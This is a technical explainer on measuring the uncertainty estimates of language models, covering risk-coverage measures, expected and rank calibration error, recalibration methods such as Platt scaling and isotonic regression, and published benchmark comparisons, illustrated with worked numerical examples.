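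*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact weight of an error in a large population is −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of answers with the same or lower confidence. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3, and one at the 99th percentile 4.6.

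As a result, AURC can improve when both the model and the ranking get worse. Traub and colleagues demonstrate this with 20 predictions, but ten are enough:

| System | Positions of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 9, 10 | 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| Q | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.256 | 0.170 |

System Q makes more mistakes and ranks its answers worse, but has the better AURC. System P's single confident error raises its selective risk to 100% at the lowest coverage and 50% at the next-lowest.

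Traub and colleagues found the same reversal between two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method with the higher accuracy and better ranking had the worse AURC. The model using that method made 446 errors, and four of them produced the first four peaks in the risk curve, up to about 27% coverage. The most confident errors of both methods were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so the better method's AURC may have been worse partly because of mistakes in the labels.

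Their replacement, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), counts the answers that are both accepted and wrong as a share of all answers. This is the whole-set curve again, without the normalization. For right-or-wrong labels,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2.

For A this gives 0.125 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.16/2 = 0.11, compared with 0.20 for random scores and 0.08 for the best order. The average calculated earlier was higher, at 0.13, because it used the ten steps directly, while the formula joins them with straight lines. Twice the AUGRC is the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence.

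AUGRC always falls when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed. It weights each error in proportion to its place in the ranking, so an error at the 99th percentile counts about twice as much as one in the middle, compared with nearly seven times as much in AURC.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scoring methods on six image datasets. Ranking the methods by AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. The study tested only image classifiers, so the results don't show how often the choice of measure would change a comparison of language models.

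The case against AURC depends partly on how it is used. Like AUPRC, AURC emphasizes the top of the ranking, which suits someone who will accept only a few answers. But most papers use AURC as a general summary, and a general summary that ranks system Q above system P is hard to defend.

When several detectors score the same answers, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC ranks the detectors in the same order as AUROC. AUGRC adds information beyond AUROC only when accuracy also differs, for example after a model has had further training.

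*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for that purpose. The paper compares two ways of training three language models: one rewards only correctness, and the other trains the model so that its repeated answers agree when right and disagree when wrong. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC over four sets of questions was 0.767 with correctness-only training and 0.834 with the new method. AUGRC barely differed, at 0.212 and 0.210, because correctness-only training made the model right about two percentage points more often. AUGRC compares the two systems fairly, but on its own it would hide most of the difference between their rankings. The paper also reports the area under the accuracy curve, which puts the original model and its two trained versions in the same order as AUGRC for all three language models.

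### Comparisons at a single coverage

Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as a measure at a single threshold, and some systems can only be measured this way. A model trained to say "I don't know" has no threshold to adjust, so it produces one point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such models with error detectors by setting the detector's threshold so that both answer the same share of questions, then comparing their error rates. Without this step, a model could appear more reliable just because it declines more often.

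A good risk-coverage curve doesn't guarantee that a threshold will achieve the risk a user wants, because someone has to choose the threshold before seeing new answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets thresholds for a range of target risks and measures the average gap between each target and the selective risk on the test set. A detector with a low excess AURC could still do badly on this measure if its scores shift between the questions used to set the thresholds and the test questions.

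Neither a single point on the curve nor the area under it shows how serious the errors are. A medical system that gives wrong doses and one that misspells drug names could have identical curves if their errors fall at the same places in the ranking. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that no measure based only on which answers are wrong and how the system ranks them can distinguish such systems. It also proves that AURC can rate one system as better when a measure that accounts for how serious the errors are rates the other as better.

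### The right answers lost to a lower error rate

A user may find it easier to judge a detector by how many right answers the system must withhold to reach a given error rate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated this trade-off with 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right answers from a Beta(1.8, 1.0) distribution, which leans toward 1, and scores for wrong answers from a Beta(1.0, 1.3) distribution, which leans toward 0. They chose these overlapping distributions to resemble the scores that an earlier study had reported for real language models.

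They then adjusted the scores with isotonic regression, which fits them to the observed share of correct answers without reversing the order of any two. This left a smoothed calibration error of only about 0.014, so poor calibration couldn't explain the results. The AUROC was 0.71.

To cut errors from 25% to 5%, the system had to discard 52% of its right answers. This is the point on the ROC curve where it lets through a fifth of the wrong answers (the false positive rate) and 48% of the right ones (the true positive rate). Yona and colleagues report that the system still loses about 28% of its right answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and that the loss becomes negligible (below 5%) only at about 0.95 or higher.

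The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. At that point the system answers 36% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is about 12%. Lowering the selective risk to 5% would mean discarding far more of the right answers, about 97% when calculated from the same two distributions.

The exact losses depend on the assumed distributions, which Yona and colleagues specify only for the AUROC of 0.71. Two bell curves of equal width would give losses of about 52%, 27% and 7% at the three AUROCs, so the general pattern doesn't depend on using Beta distributions. A model with fewer errors to begin with would lose less, since it could let through a larger share of them and still meet the target.

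Yona and colleagues collected published AUROCs for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. The best result for OpenAI's GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, while the smaller GPT-4o mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. At these values, a system must withhold between a quarter and half of its right answers to reach the 5% target.

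Some newer results are above that range. Yu and colleagues trained three models, two of which reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.93 on HotpotQA, the question set that supplied the training examples. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions not used for training, the three models reached only 0.74 to 0.80. Yu and colleagues also counted a question as right if at least half of 16 sampled answers were right, so these values aren't directly comparable with AUROCs for single answers.

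Yona and colleagues recommend plotting right answers against wrong ones at every threshold for answering and comparing methods by how many right answers each keeps at the same error rate. Otherwise, a method can appear to reduce hallucinations when it has only raised the threshold.

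## Calibration and the expected calibration error

A detector is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence *s*, a fraction *s* of the answers with that confidence are right. This condition applies to all the answers the detector could score, not only those in a test. In an example from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

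*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration with the example of a weather forecaster, taken from a 1982 paper by Dawid. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast matches the share of rainy days, but terrible forecasts can meet it. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 100% chance of rain before every dry day and 0% before every wet one has the right average. Dawid's requirement is stricter. For every *t*, it must rain on about a share *t* of the days with forecast *t*. Perfect calibration is the same requirement with right answers in place of rain.

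The calibration curve is the true share of right answers at each confidence, *c*(*s*) = P(*y* = 1 | *s*). For a perfectly calibrated detector, *c*(*s*) = *s* everywhere. The true calibration error is the average distance between the two, in an absolute or a squared form:

absolute: E[ |*c*(*s*) − *s*| ]

squared: E[ (*c*(*s*) − *s*)² ]

Here E is the average over all answers, so common confidences count more than rare ones. The squared form gives more weight to large gaps, and researchers often take its square root to return to the scale of the confidences. Suppose one detector is 0.1 too confident on every answer, and another is 0.2 too confident on half of them and calibrated on the rest. Both have an absolute error of 0.1, but the square roots of their squared errors are 0.10 and 0.14.

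Some papers, including the one by Huang and colleagues, use "expected calibration error" for the absolute form of the true error. More often, the term refers to an estimate of that error from a test set, as it does here.

### Why answers have to be grouped

The calibration curve can't be read directly from the labels in a test. If only one answer in the test has a confidence of 0.83, the observed share of right answers at that confidence is either 0 or 1, which doesn't show whether the true share is 83%.

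Comparing each confidence with its label would penalize well-calibrated detectors. Suppose a detector gives 0.8 to answers that are right 80% of the time. The distance to the label is 0.2 for each right answer and 0.8 for each wrong one, so it averages 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, although the true calibration error is 0. In the ten-answer example, the average distance is 0.391 for detector A and 0.400 for detector C. A would look slightly better, even though C's scores match the shares of right answers exactly, while A's scores are all above 0.9 and only six of the ten answers are right.

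Researchers group answers with similar confidences and use the share of correct answers in each group to estimate the calibration curve at those confidences. This works well if each group contains many answers and the curve changes little within it.

### Computing the ECE

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into *M* intervals, called bins.
2. Put each answer into the bin that contains its confidence.
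3. For each bin *m*, compute the mean confidence, conf(*m*), and the share of right answers, acc(*m*).
4. Take the absolute difference in each bin, weight it by the bin's share of all answers, and add up the results.

With *n*ₘ answers in bin *m* and *n* in total,

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) · |acc(*m*) − conf(*m*)|.

Empty bins contribute nothing. With ten bins of equal width, each including its upper end, the example gives:

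| Detector | Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9–1.0 | 10 | 0.955 | 0.6 | 0.355 |
| B | 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.3–0.4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.7–0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

A has an ECE of 0.355. B and C both have an ECE of 0, even though B does not separate any right answer from a wrong one.

An ECE of 0 on ten answers doesn't establish that the true calibration error is 0, and a perfectly calibrated detector can have an ECE above 0. If C's true shares of right answers were exactly 0.8 and 0.4, a new test with five answers at each score would produce exactly four and two right answers only 14% of the time. The ECE would be above 0 the other 86% of the time.

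### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each bin's share of right answers against its mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. A's diagram has a single point at (0.955, 0.6), far below the diagonal. C's has two points, both on the diagonal.

The diagram shows the direction of each gap, which the ECE discards by taking the absolute value. An ECE of 0.1 could come from a detector that is overconfident everywhere, or from one that is underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

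Kalai and colleagues reproduce two calibration diagrams from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The diagrams show the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs. The model was well calibrated before this stage and less so after it.

Kalai and colleagues also suggest why calibration is good at the start. Early training minimizes a loss that depends on the probabilities the model gives to real text. If the probabilities above some threshold were too high or too low as a group, multiplying them all by a constant would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove such errors. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and needn't preserve this calibration. The argument concerns a weaker property than a low ECE, because the property depends on totals at one threshold instead of gaps across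 the whole range.

### Maximum and root-mean-square error

Two other measures use the same bins. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root:

RMS error = √( Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) · (acc(*m*) − conf(*m*))² ).

Suppose 90 answers fall into a bin with a gap of 0.05 and 10 into a bin with a gap of 0.45. The ECE is 0.09, the RMS error is 0.15 and the maximum error is 0.45. With the same bins, the RMS error is never below the ECE and never above the maximum. An RMS error in one paper can't be compared directly with an ECE in another.

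The maximum calibration error suits a user who needs a guarantee at every confidence level, but it does not weight bins by how many answers they contain, so one confident mistake alone in its bin can determine the value for the whole test. The number and placement of the bins affect all three measures.

### When every bin errs in the same direction

If no bin is underconfident, the absolute values in the formula have no effect, and the sum simplifies:

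ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) · (conf(*m*) − acc(*m*)) = mean confidence − accuracy.

For A, this is 0.955 − 0.6 = 0.355. If every bin is underconfident instead, the ECE is accuracy minus mean confidence. In either case, the ECE depends only on these two averages, so moving the bin edges doesn't change it as long as every bin still errs in the same direction.

The percentages that models state tend to be too high. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. If they had a bin to themselves, they would add 0.68 × (1 − 0.79), or about 0.14, to the ECE. A model like this could lower its ECE by answering more questions correctly, without changing the percentages it states.

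When bins err in opposite directions, their errors can cancel in the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Suppose someone swapped C's two scores, so that the first five answers got 0.4 and the last five got 0.8. Mean confidence would still be 0.6, the same as accuracy, but each bin would have a gap of 0.4, so the ECE would be 0.4. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy can never exceed the ECE, but it can be much smaller.

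### Scores that are not probabilities

Semantic entropy and negative log probability have no fixed scale, so the ECE formula doesn't apply to them directly. Many researchers rescale such scores first. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, convert an uncertainty *u* into a confidence with

confidence = 1 − (*u* − *u*min) / (*u*max − *u*min),

where *u*min and *u*max are the lowest and highest values in the test set. They describe the method as standard and argue that ECE needs only a score between 0 and 1, not a true probability.

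The ten-answer example shows the problem with this. For scores where higher means more likely right, the equivalent step subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range. A's scores then run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/9. Their order is unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.875, but the ECE moves from 0.355 to 0.30. C's scores become 1 and 0, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30, so rescaling gives a perfectly calibrated detector the same ECE as an overconfident one. B can't be rescaled because the range of its scores is 0.

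The two answers with the most extreme scores determine the rescaled value of every other answer. If answer 10 had scored 0.50 under A instead of 0.91, the ranking would be the same, but answer 9's rescaled confidence would jump from 0.11 to 0.84, and the ECE after rescaling would be 0.23 instead of 0.30. Hobelsberger and colleagues' cap on the highest 2% of values reduces the effect of a single outlier, but the scale still comes from the test set.

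Two scores that always rank answers identically can have different ECEs. Dong and colleagues' baselines include a model's average negative log probability per token and its perplexity, which is the exponential of that average. For Google's Gemma 2 9B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, both had an AUROC of 0.607, but after rescaling the first had an ECE of 0.236 and the second 0.278. The scores contain the same information, so the difference comes entirely from the arbitrary choice between the average and its exponential.

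An alternative is to scale a score by its theoretical limits. The entropy of ten samples is at most 2.30, so an entropy of 0.80 becomes a confidence of 0.65. If the limits came instead from a test set where values ran from 0 to 1.6, the same entropy would become a confidence of 0.50. Theoretical limits at least give an answer the same confidence in every test that uses the same number of samples.

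Dong and colleagues tried both kinds of limit when testing their own detector, which considers whether different answers imply or contradict each other. With theoretical limits, it had the lowest ECE in 21 of 40 combinations of models and datasets, compared with 10 and 9 for two other entropies. It also had the lowest ECE most often with observed limits. Getting the same winner with both kinds of limit makes the comparison between detectors more credible, but an entropy still isn't a probability, and no theory implies that an answer whose entropy is half the maximum should be right half the time.

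The choice of rescaling can also affect how researchers interpret a model's behaviour. Taparia and colleagues converted entropies into estimated chances of error with an unspecified "monotonic normalization", and reported ECEs from 0.223 to 0.926. They also divided trivia questions into nine groups by two kinds of uncertainty. Where both were low, only 17% of answers were wrong, but the ECE was 0.635, the highest of any group. The converted scores must therefore have predicted far more errors than occurred. Taparia and colleagues conclude that the model is often underconfident. But the conversion alone could have produced the same result, and readers can't distinguish between the two explanations without its formula.

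### Rank-calibration error

Huang and colleagues propose a measure that avoids rescaling. It tests whether average correctness falls as uncertainty rises, whatever the units. Let *r*(*u*) be the expected correctness of answers with uncertainty *u*. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is

RCE = E | P(*r*(*U*′) ≥ *r*(*U*)) − P(*U*′ ≤ *U*) |,

where *U* is the uncertainty of a random answer, the probabilities are over a second random answer with uncertainty *U*′, and E averages over the first. The two probabilities are positions in two rankings. An answer among the 10% least uncertain should also be among the 10% with the highest expected correctness. The RCE is the average difference between the two positions, and it is 0 if expected correctness always falls as uncertainty rises.

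Since *r*(*u*) is unknown, estimating the RCE also requires bins. Huang and colleagues sort the answers by uncertainty, divide them into bins with equal numbers of answers, and compute the average correctness and uncertainty of each bin. For each bin, they then compute the share of other bins with equal or higher average correctness and the share with equal or lower average uncertainty. The estimate is the absolute difference between these two shares, averaged over all bins.

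Detector A's answers form five bins of two, whose shares of right answers are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. No bin has a higher confidence than the first, but one of the other four matches its share of right answers, so the difference is 0.25. The third bin has the same difference because the fourth matches its share. The difference is 0 for the other three bins, so the estimated RCE is 0.10. With two bins of five answers, the shares are 0.8 and 0.4, and the estimate is 0. Rescaling A's scores changes neither estimate.

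The RCE and AUROC both ignore the scale, but AUROC depends on how well the scores separate individual right and wrong answers, while the RCE depends only on whether the averages are in the right order, not on how far apart they are. If 61% of the answers in the more confident half are right and 59% in the less confident half, a detector with one score for each half has an RCE of 0 but an AUROC of only about 0.51. Detector C, whose AUROC is 0.708, also has an RCE of 0. B does too under the RCE's definition, because all its answers tie. Tiny random additions to B's scores would raise its RCE to about 0.5, the value Huang and colleagues derive for an uninformative score that varies continuously.

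The RCE therefore can't replace AUROC for deciding how useful a ranking is. It has an advantage when answers are partly right, because it uses their similarity to the reference answer directly and needs no cut-off between right and wrong. For GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions, Huang and colleagues found that negative log probability had the lowest AUROC of the uncertainty measures tested when the similarity cut-off was below 0.2, but the highest when it was above 0.8. On the same questions, negative log probability had an RCE of 0.038, compared with 0.151 for a measure of how widely the sampled answers were spread.

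When answers are labeled right or wrong, an RCE of 0 means that some strictly decreasing function turns the uncertainty into a perfectly calibrated confidence. Nothing similar holds for larger values. Huang and colleagues prove that a confidence score can have any combination of RCE and true calibration error in which both are above 0 and at most 0.5. An RCE of 0.04 therefore doesn't imply that a user can trust the confidence percentages.

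Huang et al. acknowledge that they have not thoroughly analysed the statistical properties of their estimate. Taparia et al. and Dong et al. had the same problem of scores without a fixed scale, and both rescaled the scores and reported ECE.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

A prominent use of calibration error is in a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The prompt asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the reference and extracts the confidence. If the response contains none, o3-mini enters 100, so a missing confidence counts as certainty. Phan and colleagues then report accuracy and the RMS calibration error, both in percent:

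| Model | RMS calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 | 4.6 |
| Grok 2 | 87 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 83 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 82 | 6.6 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 80 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 73 | 8.5 |

These models assigned high confidence to answers that were nearly all wrong. If GPT-4o was overconfident in every bin, an RMS error of 89% implies an average stated confidence of roughly 82% to 92%.

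The way Phan and colleagues chose the questions probably contributed to the calibration errors. They first tried each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and generally kept only the questions these models failed. This filter makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on each of 100 submitted questions and gets 70 right. Removing those 70 leaves 30 questions with a stated confidence of 70% and no right answers. Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 were not used in the filter but also had large errors, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although many of the same questions may be hard for them too.

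These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and provide little evidence about current ones. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 97% at GPT-4o's accuracy, but only 25% if it answered three quarters of the questions correctly. Calibration error on this benchmark can therefore fall substantially even if models don't get better at judging their own answers. Developers' reports mostly omit calibration, so it is hard to tell from them whether the error has fallen.

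Phan and colleagues interpret high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could be wrong every time and still have a calibration error of 0% if it always stated 0% confidence. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would never hallucinate, yet its calibration error would be 100%.

Both cases follow from the definition, and they show that calibration error does not measure how often a model hallucinates. They are less of a problem for the benchmark, which reports the error next to accuracy, because an accuracy of 0% would expose the first model. That model's stated confidence would also be an accurate warning. Kalai and colleagues point out that many applications would do better to withhold low-confidence answers, particularly from users who ignore such warnings.

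## Why a detector can rank well and be poorly calibrated

Detector A has the best ranking of the three detectors in the ten-answer example, with an AUROC of 0.875, but the worst calibration, with an ECE of 0.355. Dividing all of A's scores by 100 keeps their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.875, but the scores now run from 0.0091 to 0.01 and the ECE rises to 0.590.

A strictly increasing function can squeeze any detector's scores as close to 0 or 1 as one likes without changing its AUROC. As the scores approach 0, the true calibration error approaches the base rate (the fraction of answers that are right), and as they approach 1, it approaches one minus the base rate. Suppose a model gets 2% of a test right and a detector scores every right answer above every wrong one. The AUROC is 1, but if all the scores lie between 0.99 and 1, the true calibration error is at least 0.97.

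Detector B, by contrast, gives every answer 0.6, the base rate of correct answers. It is perfectly calibrated as long as 60% of the model's answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it ranks no answer above another. Anyone who has measured a model's accuracy can build such a detector without looking at any new answers.

A perfectly calibrated detector can have any AUROC from 0.5 to 1. If C's scores match the true shares of right answers, C is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.708. A detector that gave 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 1.

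### The slope of the ROC curve

Although neither measure determines the other, the ROC curve contains most of what is needed to calibrate a detector. Let *f*₁(*s*) be the density of score *s* among right answers and *f*₀(*s*) its density among wrong ones. When the threshold drops slightly past *s*, the curve moves up in proportion to *f*₁(*s*) and to the right in proportion to *f*₀(*s*), so its slope there is *f*₁(*s*)/*f*₀(*s*). Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the calibration curve *c*(*s*), the true share of right answers at score *s*:

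slope at *s* = [ *c*(*s*) / (1 − *c*(*s*)) ] × [ (1 − base rate) / base rate ].

Detector C's ROC curve has two straight pieces. The first rises by 4/6 while moving 1/4 to the right, so its slope is 8/3. Multiplying this by the overall odds of a correct answer, 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, gives odds of 4, or a confidence of 0.8. The second piece has a slope of 4/9, which gives odds of 2/3, or a confidence of 0.4. These confidences match C's actual scores, although the calculation didn't use those scores. If C had scored the two groups 0.99 and 0.98, the ROC curve would be the same and the calibrated confidences would still be 0.8 and 0.4.

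The ROC curve and the base rate together therefore determine what the confidences should be. The ROC curve alone is not enough. If the test contained ten copies of each wrong answer, C's ROC curve and AUROC would not change, but the calibrated confidences would fall from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.29 and 0.06.

The formula also explains why a perfectly calibrated detector can't have an AUROC below 0.5. If the calibration curve rises with the score, as it does under perfect calibration, the slope of the ROC curve falls from left to right, so the ROC curve is concave. Where the calibration curve falls, the ROC curve is convex. A concave curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) never drops below the diagonal, so an AUROC of 0.334, which Taparia and colleagues measured on school mathematics, means that no set of confidences in that order could be perfectly calibrated.

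### Recalibration

A developer with labelled answers can fit a function that maps a detector's scores to better-calibrated confidences, then apply it to new answers. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes this step after computing a score and before comparing it with a threshold. Four methods are commonly used to fit the function.

**Platt scaling** converts a score *s* to a confidence by fitting a logistic curve with two parameters, confidence = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* · *s*))). The score can be any number, including an entropy. Platt scaling fits the scale to the labels instead of taking it from the highest and lowest scores in a test set. The curve keeps the order of the answers if *b* is positive and reverses it if *b* is negative, which happens when the detector ranks answers backwards.

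**Temperature scaling** converts a confidence *s* to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), divides by its one parameter, a temperature *T*, and converts back. A temperature above 1 pulls confidences toward 0.5, but none can cross 0.5. When each answer has a single confidence, scaling never changes how the answers rank. On multiple-choice questions, developers usually apply the temperature to all the options at once, which can change how answers to different questions rank. With *T* = 2, a top option at 0.63 against two others at 0.185 drops to 0.48, while another question's top option at 0.51 against 0.49 and 0 drops only to about 0.50.

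**Isotonic regression** fits the labels with the function that has the smallest squared error among those that never decrease as the score rises. Where the labels contradict the score's order, it assigns neighbouring answers the same value, the average of their labels.

**Histogram binning** divides the scores into bins and sets each answer's confidence to the share of correct answers in its bin. Answers in the same bin therefore tie, and a bin of higher scores can get a lower confidence than the bin below it.

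Applied to detector A, with the ten labels used for fitting, the methods give very different results:

| Method | A's new confidences | New AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (*T* ≈ 6.7) | 1.00 for answer 1, then 0.67 down to 0.59 | 0.875 |
| Platt scaling | 0.98 down to 0.09 | 0.875 |
| Isotonic regression | 1 for answers 1–4, 0.5 for 5–8, 0 for 9–10 | 0.917 |
| Histogram binning, two bins of five answers | 0.8 for answers 1–5, 0.4 for 6–10 | 0.708 |
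| Histogram binning, ten equal-width bins | 0.6 for all | 0.500 |

The last two rows show detectors C and B, which are recalibrated versions of A that have lost some or all of its ranking through ties. Temperature scaling keeps the ranking but can't correct the scale, because all of A's scores are above 0.5 and temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5.

Isotonic regression raises AUROC here because it removes the dips in the ROC curve, and it can never lower AUROC on the answers used for fitting. On new answers, the ties it creates can lower AUROC overall. It also assigns confidences of 1 and 0 based on only four and two answers, respectively, far too few to justify certainty. Platt scaling gives less extreme confidences, but its ECE on these ten answers would be 0.29, mostly because seven of them end up alone in their bins. A researcher who chose the method by ECE would therefore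 prefer B's constant.

### The limits of recalibration

A map that isn't strictly increasing can raise AUROC if the original order was partly wrong, but the highest AUROC it can reach is the one from ranking answers by *c*(*s*). Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, prove a related limit for continuous scores:

| AUROC − 0.5 | ≤ √( *I* / (2 · base rate · (1 − base rate)) ),

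where the bars on the left mean the absolute value and *I* is the mutual information between score and label, a measure of how much the score reduces uncertainty about the label. With a base rate of 0.6, the label has 0.67 units of uncertainty (nats). A score that removes only 0.01 of them can't have an AUROC above 0.64. No function of the score contains more information than the score itself, so recalibration can't get around the limit.

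Srey and colleagues also tested recalibration on ten scores, five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They recalibrated with a small neural network that takes only the score as input. For Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, this reduced the ECE of stated confidence on science questions from 0.581 to 0.003, while AUROC stayed at 0.695. The ECE of sequence probability on trivia fell from 0.289 to 0.129, with AUROC unchanged at 0.833.

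Some scores gained a lot of AUROC because the network doesn't have to be increasing. On questions about little-known people and things, the AUROC of one score based on Gemma 2 9B's hidden states went from 0.185 to 0.815. The new value is exactly one minus the old one, so the network apparently reversed the order. On trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Ministral rose from 0.554 to 0.747, which a reversal can't explain. Accuracy must have risen with the score over part of its range and fallen over another part.

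Calibration didn't always improve. For one of Ministral's scores on the little-known subjects, the ECE rose from 0.188 to 0.284. Srey and colleagues trained the network partly to rank answers well, and they note that this can distort the probabilities.

They also corrupted half of the labels used to train the maps for Ministral on science questions. Averaged over the ten scores, ECE still fell by 0.22, compared with 0.27 with clean labels, but AUROC fell by 0.15 instead of rising by 0.05. The maps probably learned little more than a rough average, which was enough for most of the improvement in ECE.

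Better ranking requires more information. Srey and colleagues obtained higher AUROCs by giving the network two different scores, and Valentin and colleagues combined several with logistic regression. Valentin and colleagues also recalibrated within overlapping groups of answers, a technique called multicalibration. Suppose answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right 95% of the time in geography and 60% of the time in law. A single recalibration map must give both kinds of answer the same confidence. Using a separate map for each topic corrects both confidences and places these geography answers above the law answers, which improves the ranking because the score now takes the topic into account.

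### Decisions at a fixed threshold

Suppose a user considers an undetected error as bad as having to make ten checks, and so accepts answers with a confidence above 0.9 and checks the rest. Detector A scores all ten answers above 0.9, so the user accepts them all, including four wrong ones, which is as bad as making 40 checks. With B or C, the user checks all ten answers. The detector with the best ranking therefore gives a result four times as bad as the one that doesn't rank the answers at all. After Platt scaling, the user would accept A's top three answers, all correct, and check the other seven. This result is optimistic, because the scaling was fitted to the same ten answers.

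*Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) measures how well AUROC predicts the accuracy of decisions when the threshold comes from other data. It tests 11 detectors that judge whether generated text is faithful to its source, on nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. For each dataset, Opitz fitted Platt scaling on the other eight, accepted texts with a confidence above 0.5 and counted the correct decisions.

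The detectors had an average AUROC of 0.739 but an average accuracy of only 64.0%. When Opitz fitted Platt scaling on part of the same dataset instead, accuracy rose to 72.3%. The detector with the highest AUROC (0.815) came second in accuracy (74.0%), behind one with an AUROC of 0.807 and an accuracy of 75.0%.

Individual datasets produced much larger gaps. On one set of summaries, a detector with an AUROC of 0.772 made the right decision only 21.3% of the time. Two other detectors were right exactly 18.4% of the time, which suggests that they rejected every summary and that accepting every one would have been right 81.6% of the time. The formula for the ROC slope may explain these results, because it implies that if faithful texts are much more common in the new dataset than in the ones used for fitting, every confidence comes out too low, even if the ROC curve is the same.

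A poor detector can also have high accuracy. On another dataset, BLEU, a simple measure of word overlap, had an AUROC of 0.493 but an accuracy of 89.8%, probably because nearly all the texts were unfaithful and it rejected them. Opitz therefore also reports kappa, which corrects accuracy for agreement expected by chance. With the best of three fitting methods for each detector, average kappa was 0.24 when thresholds came from other datasets and 0.31 when they came from the same one. The loss from using other datasets' thresholds is smaller on this measure.

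The study shows that a good ranking is less useful without labelled answers of the right kind to set the threshold. It doesn't show that AUROC mismeasures how well a detector ranks texts. Which calibration method works better also depends on the labels. Isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling when both used labels from the same dataset (73.7% against 72.3%), but worse when the labels came only from other kinds of text (62.8% against 64.0%).

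### Published comparisons

In a clinical study, different methods did best on ranking and on calibration. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B predict acute kidney injury from the records of 300 hospital admissions. Given four worked examples, the model was right 68.3% of the time but stated a confidence of about 0.937 almost regardless of the case.

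The researchers then trained two replacements for this stated confidence. Both use seven measurements, including the confidence of XGBoost, a conventional prediction model, and how much XGBoost and the language model agree on which facts in the record matter.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.254 | 0.533 |
| Logistic regression | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| XGBoost with Platt scaling | 0.080 | 0.710 |

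The logistic regression has the lowest ECE but is close to detector B. The 95% interval for its AUROC, by the Hanley–McNeil formula, is 0.48 to 0.62, which includes the chance value of 0.5. The interval for the second replacement is 0.65 to 0.77. A constant confidence of 0.683 would have had a lower ECE than either method. A doctor who wants to know which predictions to check should choose the second replacement, despite its higher ECE.

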